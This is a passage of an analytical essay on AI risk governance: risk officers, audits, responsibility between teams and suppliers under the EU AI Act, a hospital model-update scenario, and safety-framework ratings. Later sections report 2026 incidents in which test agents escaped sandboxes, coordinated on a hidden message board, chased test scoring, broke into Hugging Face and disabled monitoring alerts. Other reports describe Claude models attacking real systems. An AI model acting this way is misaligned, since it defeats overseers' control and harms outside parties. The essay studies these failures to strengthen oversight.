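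The code adds separation of monitoring from research, resources, suitable incentives and protection from retaliation. None of this gives the risk function a veto. A good reason not to give it one is that product managers may stop worrying about danger if they know somebody else will stop a dangerous launch. Ownership of the risk would then gradually move to the risk officer, who knows the product less well.

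But advice is easy to ignore four days before a launch. Duball mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before a serious incident. The coding agent's company therefore goes a little further than Schuett and lets its risk officer impose a 10-day hold. The hold gives the team time to finish its tests, though it doesn't settle whether the product is safe. Anyone who wants to lift it early must sign a written decision, which internal audit will later read.

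The risk officer also needs some protection from dismissal, since a chief executive who can't overrule a hold may still be able to fire the person who imposed it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommends that the board or its risk committee approve any dismissal of a bank's chief risk officer. An AI company could easily adopt this rule.

### Auditing without settled standards

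Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that other companies also follow. No comparable rules exist for the safety of a coding agent. Without them, an auditor's opinion may have little value, but the company can still advertise it as an independent audit.

Schuett acknowledges that AI-specific internal auditing is still in its infancy, but this is a stronger objection to some of the audits he lists than to others. A compliance audit needs a law, standard or principle to check against. In a risk audit, the auditor looks for dangers that nobody has listed, as a red team does, and can report a way to delete a customer's database without consulting any standard.

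An auditor can also check whether a company meets its own requirements. For the coding agent, the auditor would check whether the 50 actions a year are based on a complete count, whether the tests used the version that customers have, and whether anyone released a product during a hold. Such an audit would reveal requirements the company had failed to meet, but not requirements that were too weak.

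The EU code gives little guidance on internal assurance. It requires such assurance to be "appropriate", which the European Commission's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. The code is more precise about outsiders, who count as independent only if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and the company does not control their conclusions. The lead drafters expected the details to change. They recommended that the Commission review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and that the AI Office add guidance in the meantime.

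Mascellino reports that signatories of the Joint Commitment agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They have the knowledge to do this well, but they would also be writing the rules for their own audits. The American and international boards that set accounting standards are formally independent of the companies that must follow them, and AI companies could fund a similar body.

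It would be a mistake to delay all audits until such a body exists, because its members would then have little practical experience to draw on. Until then, auditors can state in each report what they compared the system with. For the coding agent, they could confirm that the company stayed within its limit of 50 destructive actions a year, and add that nobody outside the company had judged whether that limit was acceptable.

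## Responsibility between teams and between companies

The coding agent's permission system and monitor both relied on an inventory that neither engineering team owned. The company caught the problem before release because its risk team tested the two safeguards together and one product lead was responsible for the total risk. In many hand-offs, nobody has that responsibility. Each side checks its own work, finds nothing wrong, and assumes the problem is the other side's.

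### Why owning the parts isn't enough

Software companies usually assign each component to a team, which fixes it when it breaks. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that this works only under three conditions: the same input always gives the same output, changes arrive as visible updates, and people can trace every action to a piece of code and its owner. AI agents can violate all three.

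Companies tend to leave three kinds of risk without an owner. The first is that a tool an agent uses, such as a payment service, can gradually stop matching its description when nobody is responsible for comparing the two. The second is that a series of actions can do harm even though each one is permitted, as when one copy of the coding agent paused the backups and another deleted the old ones. The third is that one team can misread another's output. Suppose a fraud model gives a payment a score of 0.73, and another team's software treats every score above 0.5 as proof of fraud and freezes the customer's account. The second team didn't know that the model's team meant the score only as an estimate.

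Iyer gives Australia's Robodebt scheme as a real example of a failed hand-off. An automated system treated averaged estimates of people's income as exact figures for each fortnight, and the government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. The estimates came from simple arithmetic, but a learned model's output could be misread in the same way.

Iyer compares teams on seven dimensions: how predictable the system's outputs are, how much it does without human approval, how the team tests it, who owns the risks, what triggers an alarm, which data the system can reach, and how quickly and visibly it changes. There are three standard profiles. Conventional teams build ordinary software. In hybrid teams, AI makes recommendations and people approve anything irreversible. "AI-native" teams run agents that carry out many steps on their own.

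Iyer gave each profile a set of owners, tests, alarms, monitoring and powers, and scored it against a list of possible failures. Each failure gets 0 to 2 points each for detection, containment and escalation, which means reaching someone who is responsible for the problem. Zero means nothing is in place, and 2 means the team can deal with the failure directly. A total of 2 or less out of 6 counts as low coverage.

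In one scenario, after a team updates its model, the average output stays the same but individual outputs vary more. Detection scores 0 because the outputs stay within their agreed range and trigger no alarm. Containment scores 1 because the team can restore the old model once someone traces the fault. Escalation scores 0 because neither team is responsible for handling the problem, so the total is 1. If the receiving team monitors how much its inputs vary and is responsible for that check, detection and escalation each rise to 1 and the total becomes 3.

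No failures had low coverage in the conventional and hybrid profiles, but 5 out of 15 did in the AI-native profile. Escalation scored 0 in four of those five. When Iyer added owners for tool interfaces, chains of actions and hand-offs, and changed nothing else, coverage of all five rose above the low band.

Iyer scored modelled teams rather than observing real ones, and the result is largely built in because the AI-native profile lacks those owners by definition. Iyer openly names this as the one premise on which the finding rests. The evidence that real teams fit the premise is thin, consisting of public incidents and a panel of three engineering managers, who had seen nearly all the failures or found them plausible. The study also leaves out failures that a conventional team can't have, such as an agent exceeding its task. This is a reasonable choice, but because of it the scores don't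 show that conventional teams manage risk better.

The study is more useful as a list of places to look for a missing owner. Iyer's remedy gives each of them an owner, an alarm and a power to act:

| What needs an owner | What should raise an alarm | What the owner may do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | The tool does something its description doesn't cover | Disable the tool or keep it at a tested version |
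| Chain of actions | The combined effect goes beyond the task | Stop the run |
| Hand-off between teams | Outputs vary more than before or change shape | Have both teams undo the damage together |
| Model version | Quality declines or behaviour drifts | Restore the earlier model after checking who depends on it |
| Unannounced changes | A model, prompt, tool or stored memory has changed | Freeze the system until somebody has checked it |

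The owner of a hand-off needs authority on both sides of it. If the fraud team restores its old model, the accounts the other team has already frozen stay frozen. Iyer wants the two teams to name this owner jointly. The owner should be one person, because two owners could each wait for the other to act.

### Dividing the work between companies

Companies need a contract, a law or at least an agreed principle to divide responsibility between them because, unlike teams in the same company, they have no common boss who can appoint an owner.

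*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends that a company take on a risk management task if it has substantially more information, capability or opportunity to develop capability than others in the supply chain. The company should also do so if it has enough of these to act constructively, even if another company has more. Companies' duties can therefore overlap, which helps if they check different things but can also lead each to rely on the other.

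Under this rule, model developers run the tests that require access to the model or its training data, and tell their customers about the model's limits and about incidents. Companies that build on or deploy the model assess the risks of their own use, ask for information they lack, and report serious flaws that could affect others to the developer. A company that trains the model further should consider repeating some of the developer's tests, because the new version may have abilities the original lacked. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report co-led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, similarly ties responsibility to each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond.

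The EU's AI Act assigns duties by legal role. The provider puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a European Commission website, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Since the Digital Omnibus, this explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for tests. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

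Article 25 also covers suppliers of components, including AI models. They and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing what information, access and other help the provider will get. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to believe that using the system as instructed creates a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same starting dates as for Article 9, December 2027 and August 2028.

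Legal roles are easier to apply than the Berkeley rule, because a company can usually tell whose name is on a product, while two companies may disagree about which has "substantially" more capability. But a company can have a legal role without knowing enough to carry it out. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the Act has few rules on how companies should notify each other when they modify a system.

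### An unannounced update at a hospital

Suppose a small software firm adapts a general-purpose model to read patients' notes and warn doctors when a prescribed dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. A hospital uses the tool on 2,000 prescriptions a day. Then the model's developer replaces the model with a newer version without telling anyone. The new version does better on most tests but often misreads kidney results in the format this hospital's laboratory uses.

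If the tool is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, it is high-risk under the AI Act. The firm is its provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the developer supplies a component. The firm would also become the provider of a new general-purpose model if it changed the developer's model enough. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model, and a small firm would use far less.

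| Task | Berkeley rule | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Each company, for what it is able to see | Firm monitors its product. Hospital monitors use, following the firm's instructions. Developer helps as agreed in writing |
| Report | Firm or hospital tells the developer, which shares what it reasonably can | Hospital tells the firm and the authorities. Firm reports serious incidents to the authorities |
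| Fix | Each company, as far as it is able | Hospital suspends use. Firm corrects the product |
| Pay | Not covered | Not covered in Articles 25 and 26 |

The hospital would struggle to detect the error. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 daily prescriptions contain a dangerous dose. The old model missed 2% of these, or 0.4 a day on average, and the new one misses 10%, or 2 a day. Both models also give 40 false alarms a day, so the daily number of warnings falls only from about 60 to 58, while it normally varies by about 8 in either direction by chance. Anyone watching only this number would need about three months to be reasonably sure that it had fallen, and by then the new model would have missed about 150 more dangerous doses than the old one would have.

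If the firm runs the same 1,000 dangerous test prescriptions through the tool every night, it could find the error overnight, because the number of misses would jump from about 20 to about 100. The developer may never find the error, because it doesn't have these test cases, but it is the only company that knows the model has changed. So the developer should announce the update, and the firm should test the new version before any hospital uses it. The hospital's pharmacists should still check a sample of prescriptions by hand, in case the model misses a kind of dangerous prescription that the test set also lacks.

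*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes this kind of news as something the supplier "pushes" to its customers without waiting for a request, since a customer can't ask about a change it doesn't know of. Article 25 doesn't explicitly require this, so the firm has to get it into the written agreement. A high-risk system also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which includes a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. An update that causes five times as many missed doses could well qualify, but the firm can't apply the test if it hasn't heard about the update.

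Even an announced and well-tested update can cause problems in another company's product. Schnurr describes a hospital where one company's tool estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another company's tool uses that estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are after surgery. An update makes the first tool more accurate for elderly patients. The second tool was tuned to the old scores, so it may now give worse warnings even though it hasn't changed. This can happen without the update or either tool breaking any rule. The hospital connected the two tools, so it should be responsible for that connection and ask for them to be tested together.

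If a missed dose injures a patient, the hospital has to tell the firm immediately and then the authorities. The firm should also tell the developer, as the Berkeley guidance recommends, because other products may use the same model. Schnurr notes that the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to authorities but creates no equivalent duty for supply chain companies to help each other investigate. The firm may also be unable to see logs kept inside the developer's service. A contract could partly solve this by requiring the developer to record which version of the model produced each answer.

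The quickest fix is for the hospital to stop using the tool and have pharmacists check the riskiest drugs. The firm can then return to the old model, if the developer has kept it available, while the developer works on the new one. As with the frozen bank accounts, restoring the old model doesn't undo what people have already done with the new model's output. If the error lasted five days, the hospital has 10,000 prescriptions to recheck. The firm can run them through the old model, which would give the hospital about 300 warnings to review.

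### Who pays

A Canadian case shows why the hospital couldn't simply blame the software. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A page linked in the same answer ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

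In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything there, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

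The Air Canada case was a small claim, and the company that supplied the chatbot wasn't a party, so the decision doesn't settle what a supplier owes a deployer. Air Canada lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a hospital that had checked its tool properly might have a better defence. Ryan and colleagues explain that where liability depends on fault, a court may find it unreasonable to hold someone liable if they diligently followed good safety practice. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it was careful.

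In the invented case, the hospital should compensate the patient first, because the patient has no practical way to find out which company caused the error. The hospital should then be able to recover the money from the firm, because the firm let an untested version reach patients. The firm should in turn be able to recover it from the developer if the developer had promised to announce updates. If the developer's terms exclude such claims, the loss stays with the firm, which then has a reason to negotiate better terms or choose another supplier.

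The doctor who signed the prescription is easy to blame. Ryan and colleagues call such a person a "liability sink", an operator who takes the blame for a system's output without having created it or being able to judge it well. They analyse the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost track of her path each time. The safety driver was distracted and intervened too late. Prosecutors said Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the criminal case against the driver ended in a finding of endangerment. The driver failed at her task, but Uber had also assessed the risks poorly and hadn't properly monitored whether its drivers were paying attention.

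### Developer or deployer

Model developers can do some work once that their customers would otherwise have to repeat. If 500 firms build on a model and get no notice of updates, each has to test its product every night in case the model has changed. The developer also decides when the model changes, and a customer such as a hospital can neither inspect nor repair it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* builds on four principles for dividing duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control and capability favour placing most duties on the developer, and so does benefit, since the developer earns money from every customer.

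Foreseeability is a reason to place responsibility on the deployer. A developer with thousands of customers can't know that one of them serves a hospital with an unusual laboratory format. Schnurr warns that developers may also stop selling to medical firms if their duties are too heavy or unclear. Schnurr would apply Article 25 duties only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses unless they knew of them and had accepted them. Large suppliers would like this proposal, and it comes from a series that received support or input from Microsoft, Apple and others. But without some limit, the provider of a search engine that an agent happens to consult could acquire duties meant for medical software.

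The deployer also chooses the tool, knows the people it affects and can stop using it within minutes. Air Canada's chatbot made the kind of error that a deployer should catch. The airline knew its own refund policy, and an employee could have compared the chatbot's answer with the page it linked to. The hospital had no check that easy. It makes sense to hold the deployer responsible for errors about its own business, and to give the developer most of the responsibility for changes to the model.

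For the developer, this would mean a fixed duty to announce updates and keep the old version available while customers test the new one. It could do both without medical expertise. Article 25 leaves such terms to the written agreement, and a small firm has little power to bargain with a frontier developer. The duty would need an exception for urgent security fixes, because keeping a dangerously flawed version online for another month could harm more people than a sudden change.

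## What the record shows

A developer's duty to announce updates protects a hospital only if the developer carries it out. The same is true of the limits, risk owners and committees inside frontier developers. Some evidence on whether they work comes from researchers' grades of the companies' safety frameworks and from serious incidents in 2026. Economists have also studied whether banks with strong risk officers did better in the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

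### Grades for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs this work. They are based on a framework by Campos and colleagues that ties a stated risk tolerance to pairs of indicators, so a company that manages risk well in some other way could lose points. The researchers did the grading at SaferAI, and Simeon Campos is a co-author of both the framework and the ratings.

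Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied whichever company did best on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
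| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The medians are so close that weighting the four areas differently would probably not have changed the overall result much. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow from other industries. In risk analysis, even a company that copied everything would reach only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed may still be under development.

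The lowest governance scores are for measures that should make responsibility clear. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic got 75% because it described a similar post in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Many frameworks also don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, so an outsider can't tell who would be responsible for continuing a dangerous project.

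No company scored as high as 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero for looking for risks that nobody has listed yet.

These grades cover only written promises, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents. They graded whether a commitment was present, not its quality. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph about internal audit without hiring an auditor, or lower it by deleting promises that its lawyers consider risky, even if its engineers' work didn't change. The individual scores are already out of date, since Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later.

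The ratings are better evidence about accountability than about safety. If a company hasn't written down how much risk it accepts or who decides, outsiders can't show that it broke its own rules. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may do more to help companies improve their methods than to help outsiders hold them to account.

### Problems that better documents can't solve

Some of the missing points can't be earned by anyone yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unresolved problems at each stage of the ISO 31000 cycle, from planning to mitigation. It sorts them by cause, because a regulator can't solve a problem that needs more research by demanding compliance.

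Scientists don't agree on the answers to some questions. SaferAI, for example, had to ask experts to estimate how a model's benchmark score relates to the number of ransomware gangs. In other cases, AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management, as when a developer sets risk tiers without first deciding how much risk to accept. Sometimes people agree on what to do, but companies don't do it or do it only in some places.

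Most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and cover single-purpose systems. A company following them starts by defining its system's intended use. This step is easy for a pedestrian detector but close to meaningless for a model that people use to write poems, diagnose rashes and attack test servers.

Ziosi and colleagues left out governance, monitoring and reporting to keep their project manageable, so their list doesn't show whether risk owners and audit committees work. They also warn that a stage may have few listed problems only because researchers haven't explored it much. Five months after they published, it became clear what happens when a company agrees on a safeguard but doesn't apply it everywhere.

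### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran AI agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

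OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on a message board they had improvised. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

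A flaw in the test helped cause this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on an exercise, the more likely some were to try something outside its bounds.

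Wijk and colleagues worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They had access to more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their task was to study the agents, and it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or how it had handled earlier incidents in training. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI to learn which people made which decisions.

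### Which limits applied

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to stop developing any model at the "Critical" tier for hacking until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that tier by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several experts thought the models had crossed this line. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, based this on a plain reading of the text. He added that OpenAI might be able to dispute it, because another part of the definition mentions unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones the agents used might not be severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. If experts can't agree after a break-in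 whether a model has crossed a limit, an engineer on duty that weekend had little chance of using the limit to stop the test.

The lower "High" tier requires safeguards against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when OpenAI uses a model heavily for its own research. In February, critics accused OpenAI of skipping these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown it could. The agents in July worked for days, so this defence would be much harder to use again, though OpenAI could still dispute whether a test counts as heavy internal use.

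Neither tier covered what staff should do when agents in a sealed test reach the internet. In the invented coding agent's requirement stack, this would be a requirement with a test, an alarm and an owner. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so a framework built around releases is poorly suited to such a case, and the board committee's power to halt a release was no help.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped the tests

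OpenAI's technical report contains enough dates to follow the warning signs through the company.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alarm led responders to the hacking test. They found that agents were using the shared service to communicate | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
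| 5 July | The service had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | The tests resumed |
| 19 July | Another alarm led to the same test | OpenAI began to shut the test down, and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

In hindsight, the on-call staff's advice on 27 June looks like the worst decision. They had already traced the activity to agents that were communicating with each other when they shouldn't have been able to. In the staff's defence, a hacking test sets off security alarms by design, and staff who stopped it at every alarm would never finish one. But nobody seems to have decided beforehand which signs would mean that a test had left its boundaries.

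By 5 July the case for stopping the tests was much stronger, and this time OpenAI interrupted them. It treated the problem as a security fault. Responders closed the hole the agents had used, and rebuilding the service incidentally wiped the message board. But the models still tended to look for a way around impossible exercises, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or what it meant, although on-call staff had come across it eight days earlier.

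Iyer describes this kind of failed hand-off between engineering teams. The people who study models' behaviour would have recognised a pattern that was likely to return, while the security team had the power to take the service down. OpenAI writes that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety and security incidents. It has promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, which suggests that this authority was unclear in July. Whoever let the tests resume on 7 July had perhaps the best opportunity to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI's account doesn't give that decision-maker's role.

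OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises a *Financial Times* article based on accounts from more than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter. Some of them said OpenAI had been warned, after models escaped their environments in earlier tests, that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident of this kind. These sources are anonymous, and OpenAI's report confirms only that there were early signs, not that anyone had told its leaders to change the training.

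On 4 August, attorneys general from several states ordered OpenAI to preserve written records that could settle this. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) covers any concerns, complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards for testing, including more human monitoring. If such a complaint exists, it will matter who received it and whether that person had the authority to act.

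On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter public account that concedes slightly more. The technical report says early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the public account says they "should have", which admits a failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise took the technical report to show that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

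### What OpenAI changed

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in which the agents escaped. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

The monitors can page security engineers and researchers at any hour. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If the new rule had covered that alarm, staff would have had to pause the test, because they had already found that the alarm was genuine.

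OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company has also used the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this sort of behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would perform in the next incident.

OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and stopped all use of the research model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company interrupted some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI is clearly able to stop, even at considerable cost, but it did so after the harm, when the board, the press and several governments were watching.

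Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, in what it called streamlining. A requirement can survive a reorganisation if someone else takes responsibility for it. Otherwise, the company keeps the text but loses the people who understood the reasons for it.

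### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

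Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint concerns monitoring as well as safeguards. Bonta also uses OpenAI's later disclosures against it. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, so the monitors it had extended after July were open to interference.

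OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He listed the company's actions since July, including its technical report, the independent investigation, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI says it will keep working with the attorney general's office.

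Much may depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers it "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented, and the agents did use several previously unknown flaws. Pusateri's argument may not help here, because a problem that every lab has identified is easier to foresee. A court could reasonably find that no one could have predicted the particular route, but that after 5 July another escape was likely. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

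The public knows about the case only because the two companies disclosed it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune (2026) that no existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public or even a government. The EU's code of practice does set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so her claim depends on whether such rules cover a model that a company uses only internally. If they don't, a company that had a worse incident but disclosed less could have a better public record than these two.

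### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases from that summer in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

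OpenAI's agents had to break through the barrier around their test, whereas in Anthropic's tests people had left the barrier open. An open barrier is easier to prevent. Before each test, someone can try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment and refuse to start the test if they succeed. The check takes minutes and requires no theory of how models behave, but the company has to make someone responsible for it.

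Anthropic put only part of the blame on the configuration. It also judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic was assessing its own models, so its findings are less independent than those of the outside investigation at OpenAI, though the judgement of misalignment is unfavourable to the company.

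The case also shows how one cause can defeat two safeguards. Anthropic could normally rely on the sealed environment and, to some extent, on the model's reluctance to attack real companies. Telling the model that everything was simulated weakened that reluctance, which was harmless as long as the environment was sealed. Both safeguards failed because it wasn't.

Incident counts are an unreliable way to compare the companies because they depend on how carefully each company searches its old logs, how many tests it runs and what kind. A company that never tests hacking ability, for example, won't have a hacking test go wrong. An incident can show that a safeguard failed under certain conditions and, with enough records, why it failed, but not how often the same safeguard works. Anthropic had the highest score in the framework ratings, and its tests still reached the internet. However, four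 failures, with no total to compare them with, don't show that the ratings are worthless.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In both companies, an employee who reported something odd could have made a difference. Whether staff speak up depends partly on what they think will happen to them if they do. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

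OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

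Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect information such as its models' weaknesses, and employees can break a sensible rule for a good reason. An outsider would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar information to judge the case. None of that is public, so the dismissals don't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent.

They may still discourage it. An employee deciding whether to send an evaluator an awkward test result doesn't know the details of the case either, and may conclude that silence is safer. This would hurt the outside evaluation that the EU code and the Joint Commitment both rely on, because evaluators seldom find a problem quickly unless someone inside tells them where to look. The code's protections cover information given to the authorities, not to evaluators such as METR.

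OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without conceding anything about the three researchers. It could write down what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission, and let the board's Safety and Security Committee review any dismissal that involves such contact. Managers would then have to justify the dismissal to people who weren't involved in the original disagreement. The Basel Committee's advice on dismissing risk officers at banks is based on the same reasoning.

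### Risk officers in banks

Economists can test whether risk officers make a difference at banks because there are many banks and they have published data on their losses for decades. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. It includes whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was. Pay is a rough but clever measure of power, since a low-paid risk officer probably can't overrule the head of trading.

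Banks that scored higher on this index before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and better operating results and share returns. They also had lower tail risk, which is based on how far a bank's shares fell on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a stronger risk function in one year went with lower tail risk and higher return on assets in the next.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most banks' shares fell in those years, so better returns mainly meant smaller losses. The usual signs of good corporate governance, such as an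 independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or went with worse results.

These are correlations, and cautious banks may simply be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Of 100 banks, 50 are cautious and lose 10% in a crisis, while 50 are bold and lose 30%. Risk officers have no effect on either figure, but 40 of the cautious banks have a strong one and only 10 of the bold banks do. The average loss at banks with a strong risk officer is

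(40 × 10% + 10 × 30%) / 50 = 14%

and at the other banks it is

(10 × 10% + 40 × 30%) / 50 = 26%

A researcher would find a gap of 12 percentage points, although the risk officers did nothing.

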